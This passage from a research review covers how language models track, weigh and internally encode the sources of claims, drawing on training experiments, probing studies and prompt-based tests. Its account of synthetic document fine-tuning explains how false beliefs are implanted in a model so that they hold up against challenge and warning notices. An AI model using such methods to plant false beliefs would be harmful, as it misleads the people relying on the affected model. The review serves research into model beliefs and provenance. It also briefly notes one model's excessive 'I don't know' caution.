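The model learned which outlet to follow. When TechNews was right three quarters of the time, the model followed it more consistently than the evidence warranted. The 60 percent in the last row may be chance, or a slight initial preference for the outlet whose name suits the subject. This task only required the model to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues instead asked models to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive.

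This experiment also does not show when the source had its effect. The model trained on everything together, so it may have learned both outlets' descriptions equally well and chosen between them when it answered. The two-stage design separates the evidence about reliability from the new claims, so it is better suited to showing a change in learning.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models already have such preferences from pretraining. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies in different styles. After training on both, Llama 2 7B gave a higher probability to the newspaper-style facts than to the novel-style ones in 63.9 percent of comparisons. It also preferred newspapers to social media (60.7 percent) and good spelling to bad (59.5 percent), but it favored newspapers and scientific reports about equally.

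The preference for newspapers over novels persisted when the test statements read like a novel, so a match in style can't explain it. Newspaper style also beat social media style in another English model and two Chinese ones, and its advantage grew with model size in the Pythia family.

Li and colleagues then showed how such a preference could arise. They began some biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some people, they added more unsourced biographies that agreed with one group's version than with the other's. For the rest, each version appeared once, so the newspaper's name was the model's only basis for choosing between them.

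When the two groups had equal support, the model showed almost no preference between them. As support became more unequal, it increasingly preferred the group that usually agreed with the majority, even for people on whom there was no majority. The same thing happened when every biography cited the same publication and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

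Existing preferences changed in the same way. The preference for newspaper style disappeared when newspapers and novels had equal support, and reversed when support favoured novels nine to one. Models may therefore have learned during pretraining to favour formal writing because formal texts more often agree with other texts. Li and colleagues did not test this by changing the pretraining data.

### Training on synthetic documents

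Slocum and colleagues studied how deeply a model can come to believe a false claim, using synthetic document fine-tuning. In this method, someone writes a detailed account of a world in which the claim is true, and a language model turns it into a large collection of articles, textbook passages and other documents. Further training on this collection teaches another model the claim.

A typical collection has 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The model that writes them lists types of document, then ideas for each type, then drafts and revises the texts. Slocum and colleagues mixed the documents with the same number of ordinary web pages so that the trained model would be less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. In most experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

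They tested 24 false claims, from fairly plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. The measures of belief went well beyond asking the model for the temperature:

- Use in other tasks. The model writes code for a smart oven, answers questions about safety in bakeries or estimates their maintenance costs, and another model judges whether the result fits the false claim.
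- Resistance to challenge. The model has to criticise a text that contains the claim, for example, or defend the claim over several turns against another model.
- Internal representation. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements tests whether the model's activations for the claim look like those for true statements.

Synthetic documents usually produced beliefs that held up on these measures, except for the most absurd claims. A claim's plausibility, measured by the probability that the original model gave to the false answer, accounted for close to 60 percent of the variation between claims on most measures.

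### Famous, invented and missing authorities

To test credibility, Slocum and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, make four revised versions of the documents with as few other changes as possible. For example, the background text for one claim, about a hidden pattern in financial markets, credits the discovery to an invented researcher, Dr. Elena Marconi. The revisions treat people and institutions like her as follows:

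1. Well-known, credible people and institutions replace the fictional ones.
2. Believable fictional people and institutions appear.
3. All affiliations and other signs of credibility disappear.
4. Everyday language replaces technical language.

The first three versions produced about the same level of belief. Everyday language lowered belief on some measures, most clearly when the model read full accounts of the true and false worlds and had to choose the more likely one. Slocum and colleagues note that those accounts are highly technical, which may have put a model trained on everyday language at a disadvantage. The everyday versions also tended to be more generic, so the change in style may not have caused the drop in belief.

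Other changes to the documents mattered more. The model's belief in the claim rose considerably when the documents were consistent with the background account and stated the claim directly. More varied documents helped the model apply the claim in indirect tasks but made little difference to its answers to direct questions.

Even explicit warnings often failed to stop models from believing false claims. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another version called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan", and a longer one identified the false parts. These notices weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. When asked directly, models easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy.

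Such a notice should be the most important qualifier in the text for a model that keeps track of sources, since it reverses what a reader ought to conclude. After training, however, the model retained the claim without the notice. When the training examples were instead chats with an instruction to pretend that a false account was true, the model didn't believe the claim once the instruction was gone. A similar instruction at the top of documents weakened belief without fully preventing it. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the chat version taught the model to play a role without changing its ordinary answers.

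### Why the results differ

The tags in the two-stage experiment were much more dependable signals than a famous name. Each tag covered 1,000 people, and the tags perfectly separated definitions that helped predict the answers from definitions that didn't. Harvard's name, by contrast, also appears in dubious health advice. If a model has seen a respected name next to many false claims, pretraining may have done little to make it learn more from texts that use the name. The effect of the tags shrank when they were less dependable, which supports this explanation.

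The amount of text also differed. In stage two, the model saw a single short definition of each alias ten times. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens for one claim, all of which supported it. A model can predict these documents better by learning the claim, whoever asserts it. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so with 40,000, belief may have been too strong for the choice of authorities to matter. However, it can't have been at its maximum on every measure, because everyday language still lowered it on some.

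Disagreement between sources may also matter. Berglund et al. and Li et al. gave their models two incompatible claims about the same chatbot or person, so the models could use a preference for one source to choose between them. The synthetic documents all agreed with each other, and most conflicted only with what the model had learned in pretraining. But disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because Krasheninnikov et al. found their effect in stage two without any competing definitions.

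The two findings also do not flatly contradict each other. The effect of the tags was small and took 20 repetitions to establish, while Slocum and colleagues report only that they found no strong effect. Replacing the names also left much of each document's style intact. An article that reads like a scientific report may benefit from the preference for formal writing even if it cites no one. The weaker results with everyday language tentatively support this explanation.

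*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) and *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) both find that the named source can matter when a model reads a claim in its prompt. The same model can still learn much the same from a training document, whichever authority the document cites.

The most informative next experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers could first train a model on realistic documents in which one invented institute is usually right and another is usually wrong. They could then add a small, equal number of documents from each institute that make new claims, and increase that number until the model learned both institutes' claims equally well. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, and recent work on synthetic documents has pursued other questions.

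In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) train a single model to accept any claim placed in a marked field of its prompt. The model fails their test if it follows the claim but names the prompt as its source. After training on documents about 10,000 claims, the model passed on 86 percent of simple questions about new claims, compared with 9 percent for the original model. Some training documents have true claims in the field, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the field as a sign of falsehood.

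## Traces of origin inside the model

A claim's origin could leave a trace in a model's activations without affecting its output. Researchers use probes to look for such traces, and the traces they have found are rather coarse. Probes can often detect when in training a model learned about something, or whether an answer came from the prompt or from knowledge stored in the model's weights.

### What a probe can show

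To train a probe, a researcher needs prompts with known labels, such as "early" for people the model learned about early in training and "late" for people it learned about later. For each prompt, the researcher records the activations at one layer and one token. These form a list of numbers, h, usually a few thousand long. The most common kind of probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability p that the label is "early". Training adjusts w and b but leaves the language model alone. The researcher then tests the probe on new prompts. With two equally common labels, guessing is right half the time.

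A probe that does much better than guessing shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that this doesn't show that the model uses the information. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing.

*The Right Source Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example of information that a model has but doesn't use. A speech model heard two utterances and answered a multiple-choice question about one of them. Even when the model picked the fact from the wrong utterance, probes on its activations could identify which utterance the question was about and which option matched each one, with 79 to 99 percent accuracy.

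A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examines a probe that seemed to distinguish three kinds of reasoning. Each kind came from a different dataset, so the probe could score well by recognising the dataset's format. This is a serious problem when looking for traces of origin, because texts from different sources usually also differ in topic and style.

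### When the model learned something

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, avoided the problem by making all their texts alike. As in the earlier experiment with reliable and unreliable tags, they gave famous people random aliases, this time using 16,000 aliases. They divided the people into six groups, used the same kinds of questions and answers for everyone, and trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on one group after another. They then asked the model a kind of question that had not appeared in training, such as what an alias means, and recorded its activations.

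Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged the activations for each of the six groups and projected the averages onto a plane. The averages lay roughly on a straight line in the order of training. The activations for individual people overlapped a good deal, but a probe could still distinguish the first group from the last with over 90 percent accuracy. It did less well on neighbouring groups. The researchers tested the probe on people they had not used to train it, so its accuracy can't come from memorising the aliases.

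The result also held for three small Qwen models and for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where accuracy was about 85 percent. Accuracy was around 80 percent with more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", and much more varied wording.

With extra training, the model itself can learn to report this information. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model trained on two groups of aliases, one after the other, and tuned it to say which training stage an alias came from. It was right 79.8 percent of the time on aliases left out of the tuning. The researchers don't claim that the model uses this information in ordinary answers.

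The probe seems to detect something more complicated than a date. People the model had never seen fell at one end of the line, and the most recently learned group fell at the other. An extra round of training on an old group moved it to the recent end. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five moved it further in the same direction, so the amount of training matters as well as its timing.

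Then the researchers trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together. Accuracy fell to about 63 percent but stayed above chance, even though the model had now seen every group equally recently. The researchers have no precise interpretation that fits all of these results.

### Ruling out confidence

The probe might instead be measuring how confident the model is, since the model may be more confident about what it learned recently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first ran basic checks and found that the probe did no better than chance when the model had trained on all the groups mixed together from the start, when it had no extra training, or when they shuffled the probe's labels.

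They then chose 13 statistics that might reveal the training stage. Six describe the activations, such as their overall size, and seven describe the model's scores for the next token, including how evenly it spreads its probability. To control for the six activation statistics, they sorted the probe's training examples into bins by all six at once and discarded examples until every bin had equal numbers of early and late people. They did the same for the other seven.

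At eight of the last ten token positions, a probe trained on the balanced examples did about as well as one trained on an equally small random sample. Its accuracy would have dropped to about 50 percent if these statistics explained the result. Statistics based on 20 sampled continuations of each prompt explained a little more, several percentage points at most of the positions, but most of the signal remained.

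These controls rule out the simplest forms of the confidence explanation, but the signal could still reflect a more general sense of familiarity that the 13 numbers fail to capture. The next-token statistics also come from questions about what an alias means. The training data never answered those questions, so the statistics only indirectly measure how firmly the model remembers a person's occupation or date of birth. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the training-order signal and the ability to tell known from unknown names might both reflect "some notion of confidence".

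Earlier work found a trace that does seem to come from confidence. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) reports that hidden states differ between facts edited into a model and unedited facts, and attributes this to the model's high confidence in the edited ones. A developer can't rely on such a difference to identify which of a model's beliefs came from a particular set of documents, because most claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted with synthetic documents looked much like genuine knowledge inside the model.

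### From groups of people to single examples

In the main experiment, everything about a person appeared in one training stage, and the probe identified which stage it was. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a finer test, in which every person appeared in both of two stages but with different questions in each. One stage might include where someone lived, and the other when they were born. The probe then had to identify the stage in which a particular question had appeared.

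Accuracy was only about 60 percent, even though the test used the exact questions from the training data. The signal disappeared entirely after further training on mixed data. The model seems to retain fairly durable information about roughly when it learned about a person, but hardly any about when it was trained on a particular sentence.

Training order is also a poor guide to origin in an ordinary model. Developers usually shuffle their data, as *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) notes, so articles from one newspaper are scattered throughout a training phase. At best, the order could separate broad phases, such as general pretraining and later training on selected material. Even this is uncertain, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied extra training on small models and left open whether the effect would appear in a model trained from scratch.

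### Did the answer come from the prompt?

Many chatbots search for relevant passages and add them to the prompt before answering. The answer can then come from the passages or from what the model learned in training, and users who want to check it need to know which.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether a model's output draws on the prompt or on knowledge from training. Their method, AttriWiki, creates examples in which only one of these sources is available. It picks out names in Wikipedia passages, then uses three test prompts to check whether the model can supply a name without the passage.

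If the model can recall the name, another language model removes every mention of it from the passage, so the name has to come from memory. Otherwise the name stays in, and the model has to read it from the passage. Each prompt ends with a cue such as "The [description] is called". This produces between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The best probes, which read the activations at the last token of the name, scored between 0.95 and 0.96 on a measure that averages performance on the two kinds of example, where 1 is perfect. A simple probe that combined all the layers scored between 0.91 and 0.92 at the first token of the answer, before the model had written the name. A classifier that saw only the words of the passages scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so wording also helps predict the answer, but much less accurately than the activations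 do.

The probes also reached accuracies from 92 to over 99 percent on two standard question sets. These tests are weaker than they look because every example from one set had a passage containing the answer, while every example from the other had no passage. A probe could therefore succeed just by detecting whether there was a passage.

Brink and colleagues tested for this shortcut by pairing questions the model could answer from memory with random passages. The probe still labelled 92 percent of the answers as recalled. In a harder test, the random passage contained the right answer in an unrelated sentence. The simple probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe did little better than chance. Evidently, the probes partly detect whether the answer appears in the prompt, regardless of whether the model took it from there.

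The most direct check uses prompts that contradict the model's memory, because the answer then shows which source the model followed. On these prompts, the AttriWiki probe scored between 0.77 and 0.81, clearly below its scores on AttriWiki's own examples but above the 0.64 to 0.76 of an earlier probe designed for such conflicts.

### Changing the cache before asking for the source

A user can also ask a chatbot directly whether it took an answer from a document or already knew it. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how models produce the reply, and considered three hypotheses:

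1. The model looks at the document again and checks whether it contains the answer.
2. The model judges whether the answer agrees with its parametric knowledge.
3. The model reads a trace that it left in its internal state while answering.

To separate these, they edited the model's cache. As a model processes a text, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token at every layer, which later tokens can use through attention. The stored numbers depend on everything that came before the token, so the same question can leave a different cache after a different document.

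In each test, the model received a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, and then labeled the source of its answer as "context" or "knowledge". For example, the document might be "The capital of France is Paris" or "Snow melted slowly on the hills." When asked for the capital of France, the model answers "Paris" in both cases, but it labels the source as "context" in the first and "knowledge" in the second. The researchers made their edits after the model answered and before it was asked about the source.

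Removing the document from the cache, or replacing it with a different one, never changed the report in any of the four models, which had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models could quote the replacement document when asked, so they had access to it but did not base their reports on it.

The researchers then left the document alone and copied the cached question and answer from one run into another. When they copied the cache from the run about Paris into the run about snow, the model reported context, although its document still contained nothing about France. In every run they tested, in both directions, the report matched the run the cache came from. Copying from a run with the same kind of document never changed the report. The text of the answer stayed the same, so a judgement based only on that text can't explain the change. The results favoured the third hypothesis, though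 the other two processes may still contribute to the trace while the model is answering.

Afendulev and colleagues could also change the trace directly in the two smaller models. They averaged the difference between the cached values after a supporting document and after an irrelevant one:

d = average of (V after supporting document − V after irrelevant document)

They then added or subtracted a multiple of d, which they had computed separately for each layer and for the question and the answer. Changes three times the size of the original difference reversed between 98.9 and 100 percent of the reports, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1 percent. They had computed d from types of fact other than the one being tested, such as capitals for a test on painters, so d isn't specific to one subject.

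When they made a similar change while the model was still answering, the answer itself often changed. If the document claimed that the capital of France was Tokyo and the instructions told the model to follow the document, pushing towards memory switched 71 percent of answers in one model and 51 percent in the other. When the instructions favoured memory, pushing towards the document switched 85 and 73 percent.

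This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the internal state affects what the model does. It doesn't show that such reports are generally accurate. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the unedited model had given the expected answer and source, and used only one wording of the source question. They also can't tell whether the trace records that the document contained the answer or that the model used it.

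The trace forms during the conversation and is stored in the cache, not in the weights. It therefore doesn't show whether models keep the sources of what they learned in training, which is also part of their knowledge.

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) describes a related experiment on how a prompt presents a claim. One version of the prompt says that grass is definitely purple, and the other says that there is an unverified rumour that it is. Swapping certain activation values between the two versions reproduced 30 to 68 percent of the difference in how often models followed the prompt. Here too the cue is in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that a model remembers who made a claim.

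### When the prompt and the weights agree

The passages a chatbot retrieves often repeat what it learned in training, so both sources may contribute to the answer. Gu and colleagues searched the training data of a family of small open models and found that the models did better on questions whose answers had appeared in that data, even when the prompt included a document containing the answer.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tests four methods for measuring how much each passage in a prompt contributes to an answer. All four rely on some form of removal, counting a passage as important if the model's output changes without it. If the model also has the information in its weights, removing the passage may change very little, so a passage that fully supports the answer can get a low score.

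The researchers controlled what the models knew by training them on one collection of cybersecurity documents and holding back another. They wrote prompts for 1,987 questions, each with three passages from the training collection and three from the held-back one. They used each method's scores to guess which passages the model had already learned, assuming that removing a known passage would have little effect.

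The guesses were right about half the time, which is chance level, and the best result was 52 percent. Training on the documents also changed which passages the methods ranked as most important, although the passages and questions were the same. Trinh and colleagues conclude that a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew its content.

The near-chance result should be read with some caution because the methods were not designed for this task, and the researchers had to invent the rule that turned scores into guesses. Their labels also record whether a passage came from the training collection, which doesn't show whether the model relied on its memory of that passage when it answered.

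Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) had more success with internal activations in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. They compared a model's activations with and without a passage in the prompt, and used the difference to predict whether the passage had been in the training data. Across nine models, the predictions scored between 0.71 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

However, the passages labelled as seen came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the unseen ones from after February 2018, so the method may have detected the age of the text. It scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on another benchmark, where both kinds of passage come from the Wikipedia part of the Pile. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark mixing up whether a passage was in the training data with where the text came from. A simpler explanation is that the benchmark removes the difference in dates, or that the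 models had seen both kinds of passage. The researchers also stress that a model that saw a passage in training didn't necessarily answer from memory.

### Swapping facts in the retrieved passages

A more direct way to find out where an answer came from is to change the retrieved passages and ask again. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this in *Cited but Unused* with systems that cite the passages they retrieve. The researchers looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They then replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles, and repeated the question.

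Suppose the passages say that a bridge opened in 1932 and the model answers "1932". The researchers change the year to 1958 in every passage. They attribute the claim to the passages if the model now answers "1958", and to memory if it still answers "1932", since that year is no longer in the prompt. They discard the case if the answer contains neither year or leaves the choice unclear. They also exclude questions that already contain the number.

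On 800 questions from one benchmark, the share of claims from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest of six open models to 15.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 1.2 percent at half a billion parameters to 13.3 percent at 14 billion. In the four larger models, between 89 and 100 percent of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. The two smallest models often gave no citations.

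The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the year, which was usually 18 to 40 years. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate fell to 8.5 percent with a shift of two to five years and rose to 17.6 percent with a shift of more than a century. A model may well use a passage when its year is correct and reject the same passage when its year is absurd. The test would then attribute the original claim to memory, although the model had taken it from the passage.

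In the first version of the test, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A model could therefore copy the true year from a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to remember it. Correcting this mistake roughly halved the measured rates.

About a quarter of the largest Qwen model's answers gave the false year but also included the true one and a comment that the source seemed wrong. The published rates count these answers as coming from the passages. Three people judged a sample of answers without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority judgment matched the labels 83 percent of the time, and many of the disagreements involved answers of this kind.

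### Ten ways to detect the problem

Repeating every question with altered passages takes a lot of computation, so Abbas and colleagues tested whether a method that needs less could identify which claims came from memory. The table gives the average score over the six models, on the same scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect.

| What the method measures | Number of methods | Average score |
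|---|---|---|
| How the passages change the model's prediction at the disputed number | 2 | 0.79 |
| How they change its predictions over the whole sentence | 2 | 0.67 and 0.70 |
| The effect of removing passages or keeping only some of them | 4 | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 1 | 0.51 |
| Whether the model's probabilities favour memory or the passages | 1 | 0.46 |

The usual way to verify a citation is to check whether the passage supports the claim, but this did no better than guessing in this test. Abbas and colleagues argue that such checks must fail because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. Their argument is good for ordinary use, but it doesn't explain the score here, since the altered passages contradicted the claims from memory and a better checker could have detected the contradiction.

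The best methods compare the model's prediction for the number with and without the passages. If the model already assigned "1932" a fairly high probability, adding a passage that contains it changes the prediction little. Measurements taken only with the passages present were useless, because remembered and retrieved claims looked the same.

Even the best methods mostly detect what the model already knew. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could give the right number without any passages for 220 of its claims, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. When the researchers looked only at claims the model already knew, their own method's score fell from 0.78 to 0.65. Flagging suspicious citations would have produced more false alarms than correct warnings on every model, except in a few cases too rare to matter.

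This doesn't contradict the AttriWiki result, since Abbas and colleagues measured output token probabilities and did not test probes on internal activations. A useful next step would be to run the AttriWiki probes on the claims from the substitution test. If the probes could pick out which claims came from memory among those the model already knew, they would be detecting whether the model used its knowledge rather than whether it had it.

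### How fine the traces are

Two of these traces are well supported: where a person came in the order of training, and whether the model is drawing on the prompt or its memory. Each distinguishes between only a few possibilities, while identifying a document means picking one out of millions. No published study seems to have identified an individual document or asserter from an ordinary model's activations when the prompt doesn't mention the source.

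The closest result to a trace of an asserter comes from the experiment with reliable and unreliable tags, where a probe could read an alias's tag in only one word order. But the probe may have detected whether a definition fitted the rest of the data rather than which tag it had.

Other methods find resemblances to whole bodies of text. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares a model's activations while it generates text with its activations on about 12,700 training documents from eight groups of sources. The comparison shows which group the new text most resembles but, according to the paper, doesn't measure how much each group contributed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds traces of what a model's latest training was about. These traces weaken when the training uses fewer documents or mixes in unrelated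 text, and ordinary pretraining mixes any one document with millions of unrelated ones.

Models can name the individual documents their knowledge came from, but only after training that teaches them to connect the two. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) divides the ways of tracing an output into markers that developers add beforehand and calculations of how sensitive the output is to possible sources. Neither uses a record of the source that the model kept by itself.

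The missing experiment is feasible on a small scale. Researchers would need a model whose training data is fully known. *LMEnt* (2025) provides such models, with every mention of a person, place or other entity labeled in their pretraining text. Researchers could add documents by several invented authors, matched in topic, style and timing, with each author making many claims that appear nowhere else. They would then train a probe to identify the author from some of each author's claims and test it on the rest, using only claims the model recalls equally well. If the probe identified the right author, neither topic nor the model's confidence would explain the result.

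## How models weigh named sources in a prompt

Researchers have not yet identified a claim's author by probing a model's activations alone, so most studies of authors and publishers put the name in the prompt. In the usual experiment, researchers give a model two conflicting claims, change only the sources attached to them, and measure how much the answer changes.

Experiments that name sources in the prompt test what a model has learned about sources in general, for example that a government registry is more reliable than a stranger on social media. They don't test whether the model retained the source of a fact from training, because the prompt supplies both.

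### A ranking that repetition can reverse

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested 13 open-weight models on invented facts about invented people, buildings and organisations, so the models had no earlier knowledge to draw on. Each prompt contains two tables about the same person or thing that differ in one detail, such as nationality, and the model has to choose between the two values. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer without sources and then with a source attached to each table. The difference is the source preference:

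SP = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 without sources. If that rises to 0.65 when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Every pair appeared in both orders, because a table's position also affects the answer.

The sources, like the facts, were fictional. Newspapers had common American titles with made-up place names, and social media users had names like @GrantedMortal7505. This kept the reputation of real newspapers from affecting the results, leaving only the type of source.

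All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over one marked "No source available". When both claims had sources, the models generally preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. The replies usually matched the models' behaviour and were more emphatic, but they contradicted it in 38 of 195 comparisons. A model's stated rating of a source therefore doesn't always predict how it will use that source.

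Repetition overturned the ranking. When the prompt contained one table from a government agency and two copies of a conflicting table from two social media users, every model switched to the users' version. The models also switched when both copies came from the same user, although the second copy added no evidence. But when the conflicting table appeared only once, attributed to both users, the models kept the government's version. The repeated text evidently mattered far more than the number of people behind it. Something similar may happen in training, where tens of thousands of synthetic documents taught a model false claims, and which authorities the documents cited made little difference to how well it learned them.

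Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small Gemma model to answer as if the repeated table had appeared only once, and added a prompt about credibility. In comparisons between a government source and no source, the combination reduced the effect of repetition by 79 percent. The model's preference for the government source also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

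### Users, documents and what the model already knows

Outside such experiments, a model has usually learned something about the question in training. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic. They added a statement from the user, a statement from a document, both or neither, and each statement could be right or wrong.

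Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, but the difference was usually modest. On average, users had about 90 percent as much influence as documents. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, a correct statement multiplied the odds of a correct response by 10.5 if it came from a document and by 7.9 if it came from the user. Prior knowledge of the answer had a much larger effect, multiplying the odds by about 70.

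Post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, strengthened the preference for documents. In the Llama family, users had 1.19 times as much influence as documents before post-training and 0.85 times as much afterwards.

When a model's own answer was wrong and the added statement was right, the model adopted the correction 78 to 90 percent of the time on average, depending on the questions and the source. When its own answer was right and the statement was wrong, it kept its answer only 31 to 41 percent of the time. A model's preference for documents therefore doesn't show that it judges each document well.

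### Sources that a model should ignore

In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models ignore sources that a careful researcher would not use. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, imitating sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to a fan fiction site. They gave each document the web address of its supposed source and instructed the model being tested to disregard anything untrustworthy.

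The test has three tasks. In the first, the model sees only an unreliable source, such as a story that mentions an agency's budget of $9.5 billion, and should decline to answer a question about the budget. In the second, the model also sees an encyclopedia article with a different figure and should answer with the article's figure. In the third, the model should write a factual summary from both documents without using anything that appears only in the story. The table gives the percentage of failures when the unreliable source is fan fiction and the reliable one is *Britannica*.

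| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradictory figures | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| o3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the encyclopedia over the story, so it could use the difference in quality. When it had only the story, it nearly always repeated the story's figure. All the models could also identify the better sources when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked about this separately. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described fan fiction as "not a factual source", but its summary still mentioned a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

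To check that the synthetic documents were not misleading, Ahdritz and Kleiman paired real Reuters articles with articles from unreliable sites and inserted a contradictory detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o failed on 28.8 percent of these pairs and Gemini on 24.0 percent. Gemini replied "I don't know" 22 percent of the time, so most of its failures came from excessive caution rather than trust in the wrong article. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

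### The reputations of real news outlets

*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) studied what models have learned about real newspapers, which experiments with invented ones can't show. It used vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Liao and Cao made pictures of news articles, changed only the masthead, and asked the models whether the picture showed a credible, trustworthy news source.

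They measured the answer in log-odds, which are positive when "yes" is more likely than "no". For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score ranged from +6.32 for *The New York Times*, where "yes" was more than 500 times as likely as "no", to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*, where "no" was almost 100 times as likely as "yes". The order of the eight outlets closely matched professional ratings, with a correlation of 0.88. Logos without the outlets' names produced a similar order.

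To find where this judgement forms, Liao and Cao copied activations from a run with the *Daily Mail* masthead into a run with the *National Enquirer* masthead, one layer at a time. They copied only the activations at the last token, from which the model produces its answer. Copying had almost no effect in the first 60 percent of the layers, but the effect began sharply at layer 19 of 28. A model from another family showed the same pattern at about the same relative depth.

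The experiment locates where the judgement reaches the answer, but the weights may store the outlet's reputation elsewhere. The model could retrieve that reputation in earlier layers, while processing the masthead, and pass it to the last token in later layers.

Liao and Cao also varied the quality of the articles. One version named its sources and cited public records, while the other gave the same facts with anonymous sources and sensational language. The outlet affected the score about 1.8 times as much as the article's quality did. A badly sourced article under a respected masthead scored +1.58, while a well-sourced one under a tabloid masthead scored −1.00.

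Liao and Cao's question is about the news source rather than the article, so it is fairly reasonable for the answer to depend mostly on the outlet, though they regard this as a failure to judge the evidence. When they asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answer depended on the text, not the outlet. Telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the outlet's advantage by 89 percent.

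The outlet's name outweighed the article's quality in five of the seven models tested. The name of the article's author, or of an authority quoted in the text, did not outweigh quality in any of them and usually had almost no effect.

### Trust that depends on the subject

A source can be credible on one subject and not on another. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. In an earlier study, people in 24 countries had rated such statements as more credible when they came from the scientist (4.34 versus 3.69 on a seven-point scale, in the sample Guan used).

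Guan had each model answer once as itself and once in the role of a survey participant. The models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of the twelve resulting tests and rated both about equally in the other two. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally empty physics jargon, the models favoured the physicist in ten of the twelve tests. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so other wordings might give different results.

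Another experiment replaced social roles with a record of accuracy. In a fictional village, two people forecast the level of a river every week. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each then endorsed explanations of local events, such as a summer fever being caused by the goat pens or by the spirits of a burial ground. The tags in the earlier training experiment also had records of reliability, but here the prompt contains the whole record.

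Five of the six models gave natural explanations 18 to 30 points more credence, on a 100-point scale, when the better forecaster endorsed them rather than the worse one. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points. This could be because the models gave spiritual explanations almost no credence, whoever endorsed them. Guan therefore repeated the test with the model playing a villager in a world where spirits exist. The gap remained in four of the five models and disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B.

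How forecasters explained their method also mattered. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, their advantage on natural explanations fell by roughly 5 to 18 points, even though their record was the same.

### Keeping "X believes p" apart from p

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests whether models can distinguish a person's belief in a claim from the claim's truth. One task has the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is yes even if p is false.

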